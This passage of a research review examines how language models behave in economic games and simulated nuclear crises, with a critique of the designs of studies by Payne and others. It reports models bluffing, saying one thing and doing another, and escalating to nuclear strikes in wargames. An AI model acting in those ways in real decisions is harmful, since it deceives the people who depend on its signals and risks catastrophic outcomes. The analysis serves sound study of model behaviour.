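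The largest gap between two models' average cooperation rates is 34 percentage points, between Gemini and Claude. Grok's rate moved by 64 points when only the units changed. It was the least cooperative of the five models with the smallest penalties and the most cooperative when the penalties were doubled. Changing the language moved Claude's and GPT's rates by about 34 points each, roughly the same as the largest gap between models.

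The language comparison is flawed because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the models to maximise a reward, a mistake Han and colleagues carried over when they reused an earlier study's prompts. The mistake can't explain all the differences between languages, because Claude cooperated 43 per cent of the time in French and 24 per cent in Vietnamese, and neither of those prompts contains it.

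Han and colleagues also split the variance in the cooperation rates, much as one can split it between developers and models:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 45.4% |
| Model × payoff scale | 17.9% |
| Model × language | 17.0% |
| Payoff scale | 5.8% |
| Language × payoff scale | 3.6% |
| Language | 1.5% |
| Remainder | 8.7% |

The model matters more than any other factor, so there is a general tendency to explain. But the two interactions between model and prompt together account for 35 per cent of the variation. Language alone accounts for very little because it pushes different models in different directions. GPT cooperated most in English, the language in which Gemini cooperated least.

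The study can't show why the units matter. Han and colleagues suggest that models may handle numbers below 1 differently because such payoffs are rare in text, and most of the change occurred at the small scales. Other explanations they mention are post-training, a distorted imitation of how people respond to high stakes, and the parts of the prompt that stay the same when the penalties shrink. Grok's results make a response to the stakes themselves less likely. Its cooperation rate was 88 per cent when the penalties were ten times their normal size, 65 per cent at a hundred times and 87 per cent at a thousand times. A player who cared about the stakes would have no obvious reason to cooperate less at a hundred times and then more again at a thousand.

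The effect also appeared in the opening round, when Grok had seen only the rules and the penalties. Its cooperation in that round varied by 76 points across the payoff scales.

### Opposite responses inside one average

Every prompt in the experiment also included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The averages above therefore describe an equal mix of the two personas and may not match what the models would do without either instruction.

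The mix can also hide large changes. Claude's overall rate was almost the same when the penalties were a tenth of their normal size as when they were a quarter, but combining that rate with the published gap between the personas shows that the individual personas' rates changed.

| Penalties | Claude told it is cooperative | Claude told it is selfish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of normal | 26.3% | 49.5% | 37.9% |
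| One-quarter of normal | 47.4% | 26.8% | 37.1% |

Both halves moved by more than 20 points, but in opposite directions, so someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that Claude ignored the change.

All five models cooperated more under the selfish persona than the cooperative one when no penalty was larger than 1. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Qwen cooperated 7 per cent of the time when told it was cooperative and 80 per cent when told it was selfish. Han and colleagues think the interrogation story may be the cause, since a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police. This would explain the results for Qwen and Grok better than those for Claude and Gemini, which cooperated more under the cooperative persona as soon as the penalties were larger.

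A second Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played the same matches. Han and colleagues reported its results separately because Google offered it only as a preview. At the two smallest scales, the cooperative persona raised its cooperation by 58 points compared with the selfish one. In Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the same persona lowered cooperation by 46 points. Both models received the same prompts, so models in the same product line don't necessarily respond to a persona the same way.

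### How a classifier labels a strategy

Han and colleagues compared each ten-round record of the models' play with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift.

A program checked whether the moves exactly matched any of the four rules. When several matched, as when both players cooperated in every round, a small neural network picked the most likely of them. When none matched, the network chose among all four.

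The researchers had trained the network on simulated players that followed the four rules but sometimes made the wrong move, so it could learn to recognise a tit-for-tat player that made occasional mistakes. It classified new simulated players correctly 98.5 per cent of the time when errors were rare, 93.6 per cent when one move in ten was wrong, and 81.1 per cent when two in ten were.

The models' records were often at the difficult end of that range. With the largest penalties, Claude's and GPT's moves differed from the nearest rule in about two rounds out of ten. Of the records labelled tit-for-tat, 95 per cent matched no rule exactly, as did 97 per cent of those labelled win-stay, lose-shift. The network also assigns one of its four labels even if the player is following a fifth rule, such as grim trigger, which GPT-4 seemed to play in the experiments by Akata and colleagues. The tit-for-tat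 label, for example, is best read as "most like tit-for-tat", and Han and colleagues use the labels this way.

The response profile offers a way to avoid labels. From its four probabilities, one can calculate how much a player's choice depends on the opponent's last move (*reciprocity*) and how much on its own (*persistence*):

reciprocity = ½ × [P(C|CC) + P(C|DC) − P(C|CD) − P(C|DD)]

persistence = ½ × [P(C|CC) + P(C|CD) − P(C|DC) − P(C|DD)]

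Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on persistence. In all five models, persistence was higher than reciprocity. Results from the 2025 tournaments suggest the opposite. In the profiles that Payne and Alloui-Cros published for a 10 per cent ending probability, GPT-4o Mini has a reciprocity of 0.54 and a persistence of 0.36, and the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash are almost identical.

The personas could account for much of this difference. If a model always cooperates under one persona and always defects under the other, its last move perfectly predicts its next move when researchers pool the two groups. The model then looks extremely persistent, even though it is only following its instructions. Qwen came close to behaving this way.

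### Fairness depends on the description

In the *dictator game*, one player divides a sum of money between themselves and a second player, who has no say in the result. A purely selfish player keeps everything. Since the first player has nobody to fear or impress, researchers often treat the amount given away as a measure of concern for others.

Economists at the Federal Reserve and Stanford gave this game to ten open-weight models in *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026). In their version, if the second player rejected the offer, the first player kept the whole pot, so rejection was no threat. Most of the models offered close to half. Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

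The role assigned in the prompt greatly changed how much several models chose to give away. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving about 1 per cent when it advised the player dividing the money, but gave about 16 per cent when the prompt addressed it directly as that player. It gave about 44 per cent when the prompt first described a game between Player A and Player B and then asked it to be Player A. Llama 4 Scout also went from about 1 per cent as an adviser to about 45 per cent as a player.

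Cook and colleagues then disguised the game, a technique they call *prompt masking*. In one version, a currency trader holds euros worth $100,000 and can offer them to a buyer at a discount of p. The trader receives (1 − p) × $100,000 if the buyer accepts, and otherwise sells at the market price for the full $100,000. The discount corresponds to the gift in the dictator game, and the trader earns the most by offering no discount.

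Offers generally fell towards zero as the descriptions became more anonymous and technical. In the currency versions, both Llama 4 models offered nothing.

The masking shows that the models' generosity depends on the choice being presented as an act of sharing, but this doesn't mean they are selfish underneath. A trader ordinarily has no reason to give a stranger a discount, whereas a request to divide a pot "between us" invites the player to think about fairness. Cook and colleagues point out that people also give less when the other party is more distant.

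Some of the generosity may also come from recalled research. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified an offer of 40 per cent on the grounds that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent. That is a good argument in the ultimatum game, where the proposer gets nothing if the offer is rejected, but it is irrelevant when a rejection doesn't reduce the proposer's payoff. The models' written reasoning suggested that masking worked partly by steering them away from recalled information about such experiments.

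The wording also affects attempts to measure preferences more formally. Cook and colleagues used a standard economic formula in which a player who offers a share p of the pot gets a value of

(1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − γ × max(2p − 1, 0).

The first term is the share that the player keeps. The weight α penalizes keeping more than half, and γ penalizes giving away more than half. Below an even split, each extra percentage point offered reduces the player's share by one point and the gap between the two players' shares by two. Offering half is therefore best if α is above ½, and offering nothing is best if it is below.

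The estimates of α were 3.7 for OLMo 2, 1.5 for Phi 4 and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Cook and colleagues cite human averages of 0.42 and 0.49 for the two weights, so most of the models seem more inequality-averse than people. But the currency version, which has the same payoffs, would produce a much lower α for many of these models. The estimates describe how a model responds to the familiar form of the dictator game and can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

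Detailed personas had little effect on most models' offers. The researchers gave the models 60 fictional identities, each with an age, job, education and home town. These explained 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6 per cent in every other model. The one-line personas in the prisoner's dilemma had a far stronger effect, perhaps because they were instructions on how to behave, whereas a model has to infer behaviour from a job or a home town.

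### When the rules do change

A strategic player should ignore a new cover story but respond to a new threat. In the ultimatum game, for example, the other player can reject an offer, leaving both with nothing, so a player who wants money has a reason to offer more than in the dictator game. A player who always splits the money equally can offer the same in both.

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models in both games. The sums ranged from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees, and the prompt gave the model either no starting wealth or 493 rupees. Each model answered 150 times in each of the 20 conditions. Five models offered more in the ultimatum game, and the other five gave more in the dictator game.

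| Developer | More in the ultimatum game | More in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | – |
| Moonshot | – | Kimi K1.5 |

Each of the three companies with more than one model has at least one that responds to the threat of rejection and one that doesn't, so the developer doesn't predict which group a model falls into. GPT-3.5 Turbo also switched groups at the highest stake, where it gave 16 per cent in the dictator game and offered 10 per cent in the ultimatum game.

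Polachek and colleagues conclude that the models in the right-hand column failed to tell the two games apart. They are probably right, since neither selfishness nor fairness gives a player a reason to be less generous when the other player can retaliate. However, the prompts also differed slightly in wording. The ultimatum prompt asked for an offer to a "responder" and the dictator prompt for an allocation to a "receiver", and similarly small changes had large effects in other experiments.

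DeepSeek-R1 behaved most like the selfish player of economic theory. It almost always gave nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee, although it often offered more. Its written reasoning covered how little it could offer without risking a rejection.

The instructions came from an experiment in villages in northeast India, where people offered a smaller share as the pot grew. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the same steady decline, and it offered much less than the villagers. The other nine models' offers moved up and down or hardly changed. Cook and colleagues had found that the size of the pot made no meaningful difference, but they tested for a straight-line effect, and such a test would miss ups and downs like these.

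Having some starting wealth lowered the offers of nine models but had no significant effect on the villagers' offers. Adding a sentence that asked the models to imitate human behaviour raised the offers of seven, including some that were already more generous than the villagers.

### Estimating what a model values

Raw cooperation rates are hard to compare between games. Putting five tokens into a common fund is a different act from taking five out of a shared resource, and it isn't obvious which rates should match. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to avoid this problem by estimating what a model appears to value in one game and using that estimate to predict its choices in another.

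Their *Preference-Behavior Model* has two parts. The first is a utility function, which scores each outcome:

U = {m × [(1 − a) × X + a × Y] − q × |X − Y| + v × E} / 10

X is the language model's own money, Y is its partner's, and E is an environmental score that the game reports separately. The weights m, q and v represent how much money, equality and the environment matter, and their absolute values add up to 1. A negative q means the model likes inequality. The altruism weight a divides the concern for money between the two players, from 0, where only the model's own money counts, to 1, where only its partner's does.

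The second part allows for imperfect choices, using five further settings:

- Discounting (δ) reduces the weight of consequences in later rounds.
- Short planning (ω) is the probability that the player looks only at the current round.
- Precision (β) is how reliably the player picks actions with higher utility.
- Repetition (b) is a tendency to repeat the previous action, or to avoid it if b is negative.
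- Lapses (ε) are choices made at random.

For each way of planning, an action's probability is proportional to exp(β × value + b), where b applies only to the action that the player took last time. Since the player can choose any number of tokens from 0 to 10, there are 11 possible actions, and the full formula is

P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(action with full planning) + ω × P(action with short planning)] + ε/11.

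In the last round of a public goods game where each token contributed returns 0.5 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, a player who contributes all ten tokens loses 5 and the partner gains 8. If the player cares only about money and values both sides equally (m = 1 and a = 0.5), its utility rises by (0.5 × −5 + 0.5 × 8) / 10 = 0.15. With a precision of 20 and no repetition or lapses, the player is then exp(20 × 0.15), or about 20, times as likely to contribute everything as to contribute nothing. If a were 0, contributing everything would lower its utility by 0.5, and the player would almost never do it.

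Researchers have to estimate a model's preferences and its planning together because either can explain the same behaviour. A player may contribute little because it is selfish, or because it fails to see that its partner will respond in later rounds. If researchers assumed perfect planning, they would mistake this failure for selfishness. Estimating both together also carries uncertainty about a model's planning into the estimate of its preferences. It doesn't guarantee that the data can separate the two, as Abels and colleagues acknowledge.

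### What choice tasks missed

Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games: a public goods game, a collective-risk dilemma with a threshold for joint contributions, and a commons dilemma in which the shared resource regrew between rounds. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and the partner was a program whose rule was stated in the prompt. The researchers created 500 scenarios per game with different payoffs, partners and starting positions.

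The same models also completed 15 sets of choice tasks, ten established and five new. Most resemble questionnaires. In a typical task, the respondent chooses between two ways of dividing money with another person, or between keeping money and spending it on an environmental cause. Economists trust such tasks partly because people's answers predict what they do when real money is at stake.

The language models showed different preferences in the choice tasks and the games. When the prompt gave no instructions about what to value, all three models had an altruism weight of about 0.5 in the choice tasks, meaning that they valued the other person's money as much as their own. In every game, the weight was close to zero. The environment also mattered much less to the models in the games than in the choice tasks, although Gemma gave it some weight in the public goods game, and all three models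 did in the collective-risk dilemma.

Abels and colleagues tested whether the models had the same preferences throughout and simply planned badly in the longer games. They used the choice tasks to predict only the final round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for. All three models still earned more for themselves than predicted in all three games. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of the money and left their partners with little.

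Abels and colleagues suggest that the choice tasks test one trade-off at a time, while a single decision in a game involves several competing aims. Other differences between the settings might also matter. A partner that follows an announced rule looks like a program, and a model might reasonably care less about a program's earnings than about a person's. The environmental tasks involved real causes and European emission permits, while the games awarded abstract units. Repeating the choice tasks with a program as the recipient, and with the games' units in place of permits, would help show whether these differences matter.

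A model's advance statements can be a better guide to its decisions when they concern facts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asked models how probable something was and used the answers to predict separate decisions that should depend on it. The predictions worked much better for more capable models, whose decisions came closer to following a fixed threshold, such as acting whenever the probability is high enough. These results concern beliefs, so they don't contradict the findings about preferences, but they suggest that Abels and colleagues might get different results with larger models.

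### Carrying a fitted model into another game

Behavior in one game predicted behavior in another better than choices in the choice tasks did. For this test, Abels and colleagues gave each language model 24 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment or valuing both players' money equally. They excluded one persona with no priorities, which left 23.

The models broadly followed these instructions. The correlation between instructed and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the shared-resource game and 0.83 in the choice tasks. Agreement on individual weights could be much worse. When the persona cared only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight should have been 1. It averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

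The researchers then used all the settings estimated in one game to predict moves in another, without adjusting them. They compared these predictions with those of an ideal player who knew the persona's intended priorities and nearly always made the best choice. The transferred settings usually predicted the actual move at least as often as the ideal player did. They did modestly worse only for Qwen in the shared-resource game, and for Muse when settings from the shared-resource game were used to predict moves in the public goods game.

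In every comparison, the transferred settings also gave the models' actual moves a higher probability than the ideal player did. This result is less impressive because the ideal player gives almost no probability to any move but its top choice, so it receives a very large penalty whenever a language model does something else. Counting correct predictions is the fairer test.

Results from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best. Abels and colleagues think this is because the dilemma shares a feature with each of the other two games. Contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and reaching the threshold prevents a collective loss, as protecting the resource does in the shared-resource game.

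This is good evidence that something carries over between games, but much of it may be the persona. If a model is told to "care only about the environment" in two games, the transfer shows that it interprets that instruction similarly in both. That is useful to anyone who deploys the model with a fixed prompt, but it doesn't show that the model has a tendency of its own.

The matches without a persona are more relevant to that question. In those matches, the altruism weight was near zero for all three language models in all three games. This looks like a stable tendency that the models share, so it can't explain why they differ. To show that differences between models carry over to a new game, researchers would have to predict Gemma's play in that game from Gemma's own settings, then from Qwen's, and measure how much worse the second prediction was. Kriegmair and Wulff made a similar comparison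 for word ratings.

### Predicting a model from a few scenarios

A company may not have time to estimate nine settings to predict how a model will behave. Za, Panos and Čuhel looked for a quicker way in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, which analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Their method uses a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to forecast its behaviour in new ones. The forecasts achieved an R² of 0.51 on average and 0.70 at best.

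R² compares the errors of a forecast with the errors one would make by guessing the same average every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for always guessing the average. Suppose a model's cooperation rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Always guessing the average would then give a typical error of 30 points. An R² of 0.51 reduces the typical error to 30 × √0.49, or 21 points, and an R² of 0.70 reduces it to about 16. Such a forecast is clearly better than guessing the average, but a model forecast to cooperate half the time could easily cooperate 30 or 70 per cent of the time.

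The other 49 per cent of the variance could include real peculiarities in how a model behaves in particular scenarios, which a handful of calibration scenarios would miss. Some of it may be chance. If a model's true cooperation rate is 50 per cent and researchers observe only ten decisions, the measured rate will typically be off by 16 percentage points, and no forecast can remove that error.

Za and colleagues found that identical instructions to be rational shifted the behavior of different model families in opposite directions. If a developer added such an instruction to make an agent more cooperative, the same instruction could make the agent less cooperative after a switch to another company's model.

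Both reactions are defensible, because experts disagree about what rationality requires in a prisoner's dilemma. Defection is the dominant action, so one could say a rational player defects. But suppose the players reason so similarly that they will probably make the same choice, and let r be the probability that they do. With the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a player can expect 3r points from cooperating and r + 5(1 − r) from defecting. Cooperating then looks better when r is above 5/7, about 71 per cent. Critics reply that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so the similarity should not count as a reason to cooperate.

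The models in the study cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy of themselves. Za and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on the expected match in choices rather than on whether the other player is the same model. A model that takes "rational" to mean acting on this expected match could cooperate more when told to be rational, while one that takes it to mean choosing the dominant strategy would defect more.

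R² can be high even if the calibration reveals little about a particular model, because some scenarios encourage every model to cooperate and others encourage none. Suppose models cooperate on average 80 per cent of the time in one scenario and 20 per cent in another, while a new model cooperates 90 and 30 per cent of the time. A forecast made without any data on the new model could use the averages of 80 and 20. Each error would be 10 points, while the new model's rates lie 30 points either side of their mean of 60, so R² would be 1 − 200/1,800, or 0.89. The forecast would miss that the new model cooperates 10 points more than average in both scenarios, which is all that sets it apart. A better measure of individual tendencies is how much the calibration scenarios improve on a forecast based only on other models' behaviour.

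## Simulated nuclear crises: the model's leaning or the game's design

Wargames are richer than the games described so far because they give language models a story, a long list of possible moves and an opponent that can lie. The results are better evidence of how models might behave in a real crisis, but they are harder to interpret because the story and the rules can push every model in the same direction. Even in simple games, changing the wording sometimes affected choices as much as switching models did.

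Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. By Payne's count, 95 per cent of the games involved tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons intended for military targets. The models also differed in how readily they escalated. These two results need separate explanations, since a rule that pushes every player towards war can't by itself explain why one model went further than another.

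### How the crisis game works

Payne ran 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself. One side led State Alpha, which had more nuclear warheads, and the other led State Beta, which had the larger army.

Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a *signal* (a public statement of what it intended to do) and an *action* (what it actually did). The two did not have to match, and the opponent saw both only on the next turn, so a model could bluff.

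Each model saw a record of its opponent's signals and actions over the last five turns. If the opponent had taken nuclear action far beyond what it had signalled, the model also saw that betrayal on a separate list for ten turns or more, with its weight falling by about 15 per cent a turn.

The menu had 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to where they had been before the crisis. Another 11 covered diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure, and the last ten were nuclear. Payne gave every action a number, which the models did not see. All-out conventional war was 100, a limited nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850, and full strategic nuclear war 1,000.

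The side that took the higher-numbered action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Actions at 125 or above carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which raised the chosen action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

### How far the models escalated

In the table, a game between two copies of a model counts as two appearances. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

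| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearances without a deadline | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Appearances with a deadline | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Reached 450 or more | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Reached 850 or more | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Reached 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average action without a deadline | 187 | 183 | 78 |
| Average action with a deadline | 198 | 180 | 200 |

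The 95 per cent figure comes from the 20 of 21 games that had an action at 450 or above. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself and neither side went above 125.

The figure overstates how often models chose to use nuclear weapons. The actions at 850 and 950 are threats, but they count as tactical use because their numbers are above 450. This probably affects few games, as Payne reports only three such threats before either side had used a weapon. The figure also counts escalation by accident, which could turn the forward deployment of nuclear weapons (175) into a nuclear strike (450). GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, but only because accidents escalated the actions it had chosen (725 and 950). Eighteen games had at least one accident, and Payne does not say how many reached 450 only because of one.

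The rules also rewarded escalation. A nuclear strike against a conventional attack opened a gap of at least 350 points, and the models could see from earlier turns which moves had gained territory. The prompts also encouraged escalation. One included a warning that the player would lose its allies if it backed down, and another included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action". So it is not very surprising that opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

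No model made a concession in roughly 650 choices, which Payne calls puzzling and somewhat alarming. The scoring can explain why no model surrendered, but a symbolic concession (−5) would have given up barely more territory than returning to the starting positions (0), which the models did 45 times. The prompts' warnings about looking weak might explain why the models did one but never the other. Removing those warnings without changing the scoring would test this.

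In response to the charge of priming, Payne says that the models behaved very differently when given the same descriptions of the two states. This is a good argument that the prompt did not determine everything, but it doesn't show that the models would have escalated as much under a different prompt.

### Deadlines or different scenarios

GPT-5.2's play changed most between the two kinds of game. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against other models and reached 450 in only one. With a deadline, it won six of eight and reached 450 in all eight. If the kind of game made no difference, a split this uneven in reaching 450 would occur about once in 55 times, so the change is probably real despite the small number of games.

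The deadline may not be the cause, though, because no scenario was played both with and without one. The games without a deadline were about keeping allies or a rising power challenging a declining one. Those with a deadline were about a race for minerals, an expected nuclear attack, a threat to overthrow the government, and a military standoff. A model might reasonably escalate more in those scenarios even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but thinks the deadline is the more likely cause.

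GPT-5.2's written reasoning supports this. On the last turn of the mineral race, where the side with more territory would win everything, the model wrote that it was behind and had no later turn to recover. It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the expected-attack scenario without an enforced deadline, but gives no counts.

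GPT-5.2 also defected in every last round against generous partners in the prisoner's dilemma experiment by de Melo and colleagues, so it may generally become more aggressive once its opponent can no longer retaliate. But when it played against itself, the game ran to the 40-turn limit, which both sides knew about, and the side that was slightly behind did not escalate at the end. A final turn may change GPT-5.2's behavior only when the prompt also says that the loser gets nothing. Running the mineral race with and without that sentence, and with and without the deadline, would test this.

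### Three styles and the games behind them

Payne calls Claude a "calculating hawk", GPT-5.2 "Jekyll and Hyde" and Gemini "the madman".

Claude's label has the most consistent support. Its average action was nearly the same with and without a deadline, it usually went as far as threatening cities, and it never chose strategic nuclear war. Its win rate still fell from 100 per cent without a deadline to 33 per cent with one, mostly because GPT-5.2, which had lost all three games to Claude without a deadline, won all three with one.

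The evidence that Claude was cunning is weaker. Payne reports that Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels but exceeded them in 60 to 70 per cent of cases at higher ones. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust and then exploiting it. However, a signal counted as a match if it was within about 50 points of the action, and the steps on the ladder are very uneven. At the bottom, a player could announce a formal protest (3), send troops over the border (50) and still get a match. Between 450 and 950, an action just one step above the signal counted as exceeding it.

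Payne also sorted the turns by Claude's action. Even a player that chose its signals at random would tend to go beyond its signal on turns when it took an extreme action, because few signals are higher than that action. A fairer test of the claim would count steps instead of points and sort the turns by signal instead of action.

GPT-5.2's passive side rests on five games, three of them against Claude. The aggressive side rests on eight, five of them against Gemini.

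Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. It described unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns, compared with 14 per cent for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. But the prompt described State Beta's leader as unpredictable, dramatic and "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated some of these words when it explained its play. Some of its madman style may therefore come from the role it was given. Payne had each model play both states and reports that the styles persisted, but doesn't publish the results separately for each role. Gemini also made the only deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war, in the scenario that told players to strike first.

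The clearest comparison between models comes from the alliance scenario, which several pairs played. Claude against Gemini reached 850, GPT-5.2 against Claude reached 575, and GPT-5.2 against itself stayed at 125 for 40 turns. The scenario was the same each time, so the difference must come from the players, luck or accidents. But each result comes from a single game, and GPT-5.2's game against itself was its only one without a more aggressive opponent.

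In *Shall we play a game?*, a post about the study, Payne (2026) links the three styles to those in the earlier prisoner's dilemma tournaments, but the resemblance is loose. In the tournaments, Gemini became more aggressive when matches were short, while OpenAI's model did not. In the nuclear crises, GPT-5.2's behavior changed with the deadline, while Gemini's average action stayed the same.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from RLHF, which may have taught it to avoid harmful-sounding choices unless the pressure is extreme. Payne calls this a hypothesis, since outsiders don't know the details of OpenAI's training. RLHF or something like it is also standard at Anthropic and Google, so any RLHF explanation for why GPT-5.2 differed from Claude and Gemini would have to involve something specific to how OpenAI used it.

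### A base model in an earlier wargame

An older study provides slightly more evidence about training, because it included a base model. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model lead eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations for each combination of five models and three scenarios.

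The next table shows nuclear attacks as a share of all actions.

| Model | Neutral start | After an invasion | After a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 0.13% | 0.17% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 7.09% | 6.71% |

GPT-4-Base, the only base model, chose nuclear attacks more than 30 times as often as any of the four tuned models. This is weak evidence that pretraining makes models warlike and later training restrains them, because GPT-4-Base often didn't seem to be playing the game at all. When prompted for its private reasoning, it once wrote "blahblah blahblah blah" and another time produced the opening text of a Star Wars film.

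A player choosing at random from 27 actions would pick each one 3.7 per cent of the time, so if one or two were nuclear, it would choose a nuclear option roughly 4 to 7 per cent of the time. GPT-4-Base's rate is about that expected from a player that ignored the consequences. Later training greatly reduced nuclear attacks, but this may be because the tuned models understood the task better rather than because they had become more peaceful.

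The tuned models also differed from each other. GPT-3.5 was among the most escalatory and GPT-4 among the least, although both came from OpenAI. Rivera and colleagues point out that they lacked the information about the two models' training needed to explain this contrast.

The researchers' prompt experiments provide some evidence about the effect of the game's design. Some of the nations had aggressive goals, and one wanted to expand to its historic borders by all available means. When the researchers removed all the nations' goals and changed nothing else, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent or nuclear actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 showed no significant change, but they had taken almost no such actions to begin with. None of the prompt changes significantly affected any model's average escalation score, which also counts milder actions.

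### Training text or the player's objective

Rivera and colleagues suggested that models escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts grow than about how they end. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) develops this explanation. Classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats, commitment and resolve at length, but comparatively little writing covers accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials usually express their doubts in private. A model's public training text would therefore include the threats but few of the doubts.

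This is plausible, and it could explain why all three models in Payne's games treated a nuclear strike as one more step on the escalation ladder. It does less to explain why they differed. Companies train on much of the same public text, and GPT-5.2 was presumably trained on the classic strategists too, yet it avoided escalation for 40 turns when playing against itself. Panda and Reddie also say Payne proposes that RLHF makes models escalate, but Payne uses RLHF to explain GPT-5.2's restraint.

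League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the cause may be the game. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and ran a wargame about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. They tried three versions:

- In the first, the players set their own aims. They avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations.
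- In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations.
- In the third, Red had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its terms. The players then used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that they can't tell from their results which of the two explanations is right. If "a few" means three, a version with no nuclear use in any run could still have a true rate as high as 63 per cent. The results are enough to show that a rate of 95 per cent doesn't apply to every wargame, but not that nuclear use is rare when players set their own aims.

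Besides having a different objective, League and Dawson's game let players describe their moves freely, whereas Payne's players chose from a menu on which a third of the options were nuclear. The models may also have differed, since League and Dawson don't name theirs. But a menu isn't necessary for nuclear use, because Red and Blue reached it without one in League and Dawson's third version.

The two explanations are also compatible. A model told to settle a dispute on its own terms can bargain, wait or attack. The objective could determine whether the model pushes for victory, and its training could influence how it does so.

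### An experiment that could separate them

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one model and one scenario that would vary the objective and the type of move separately. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs. The table uses invented rates of nuclear use to illustrate the results that different causes would produce.

| Objective | Moves | The objective is the cause | The menu is the cause | The model escalates regardless |
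|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players set their own | Free | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Players set their own | Menu | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Told to win the dispute | Free | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Told to win the dispute | Menu | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Payne's games are closest to the bottom row, where all three causes would produce the same result, so these games can't distinguish between them. League and Dawson's own runs belong in the first and third rows, and the objective best explains the jump in nuclear use between them. Runs for the second row are still missing. If nuclear use were also common there, the menu would matter as well.

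High rates in every row would support Panda and Reddie's view but not prove it, because something else the runs share, such as a scenario that mentions nuclear weapons from the start, could also produce high rates. A direct test would train two copies of one model, giving one much more writing about restraint, and then have both play the same game.

To explain differences between models, researchers would have to repeat all four conditions with several models. If Claude used nuclear weapons 30 percentage points more often than GPT in every condition, that would be good evidence of a tendency that doesn't depend on these features of the game. If the gap appeared only when the players had orders to win, the two models would differ in how they pursue an objective, and a single ranking of models from peaceful to aggressive would be misleading. With 50 runs per condition, a gap of less than about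 20 points between two conditions could easily be chance. Testing three models at that size would take 600 games, compared with Payne's 21.

The runs would also need a common way to judge free moves. A model or person has to decide whether "we put our forces on the highest alert" amounts to a nuclear threat, and might be stricter in one condition than in another if they can tell which condition a move came from.

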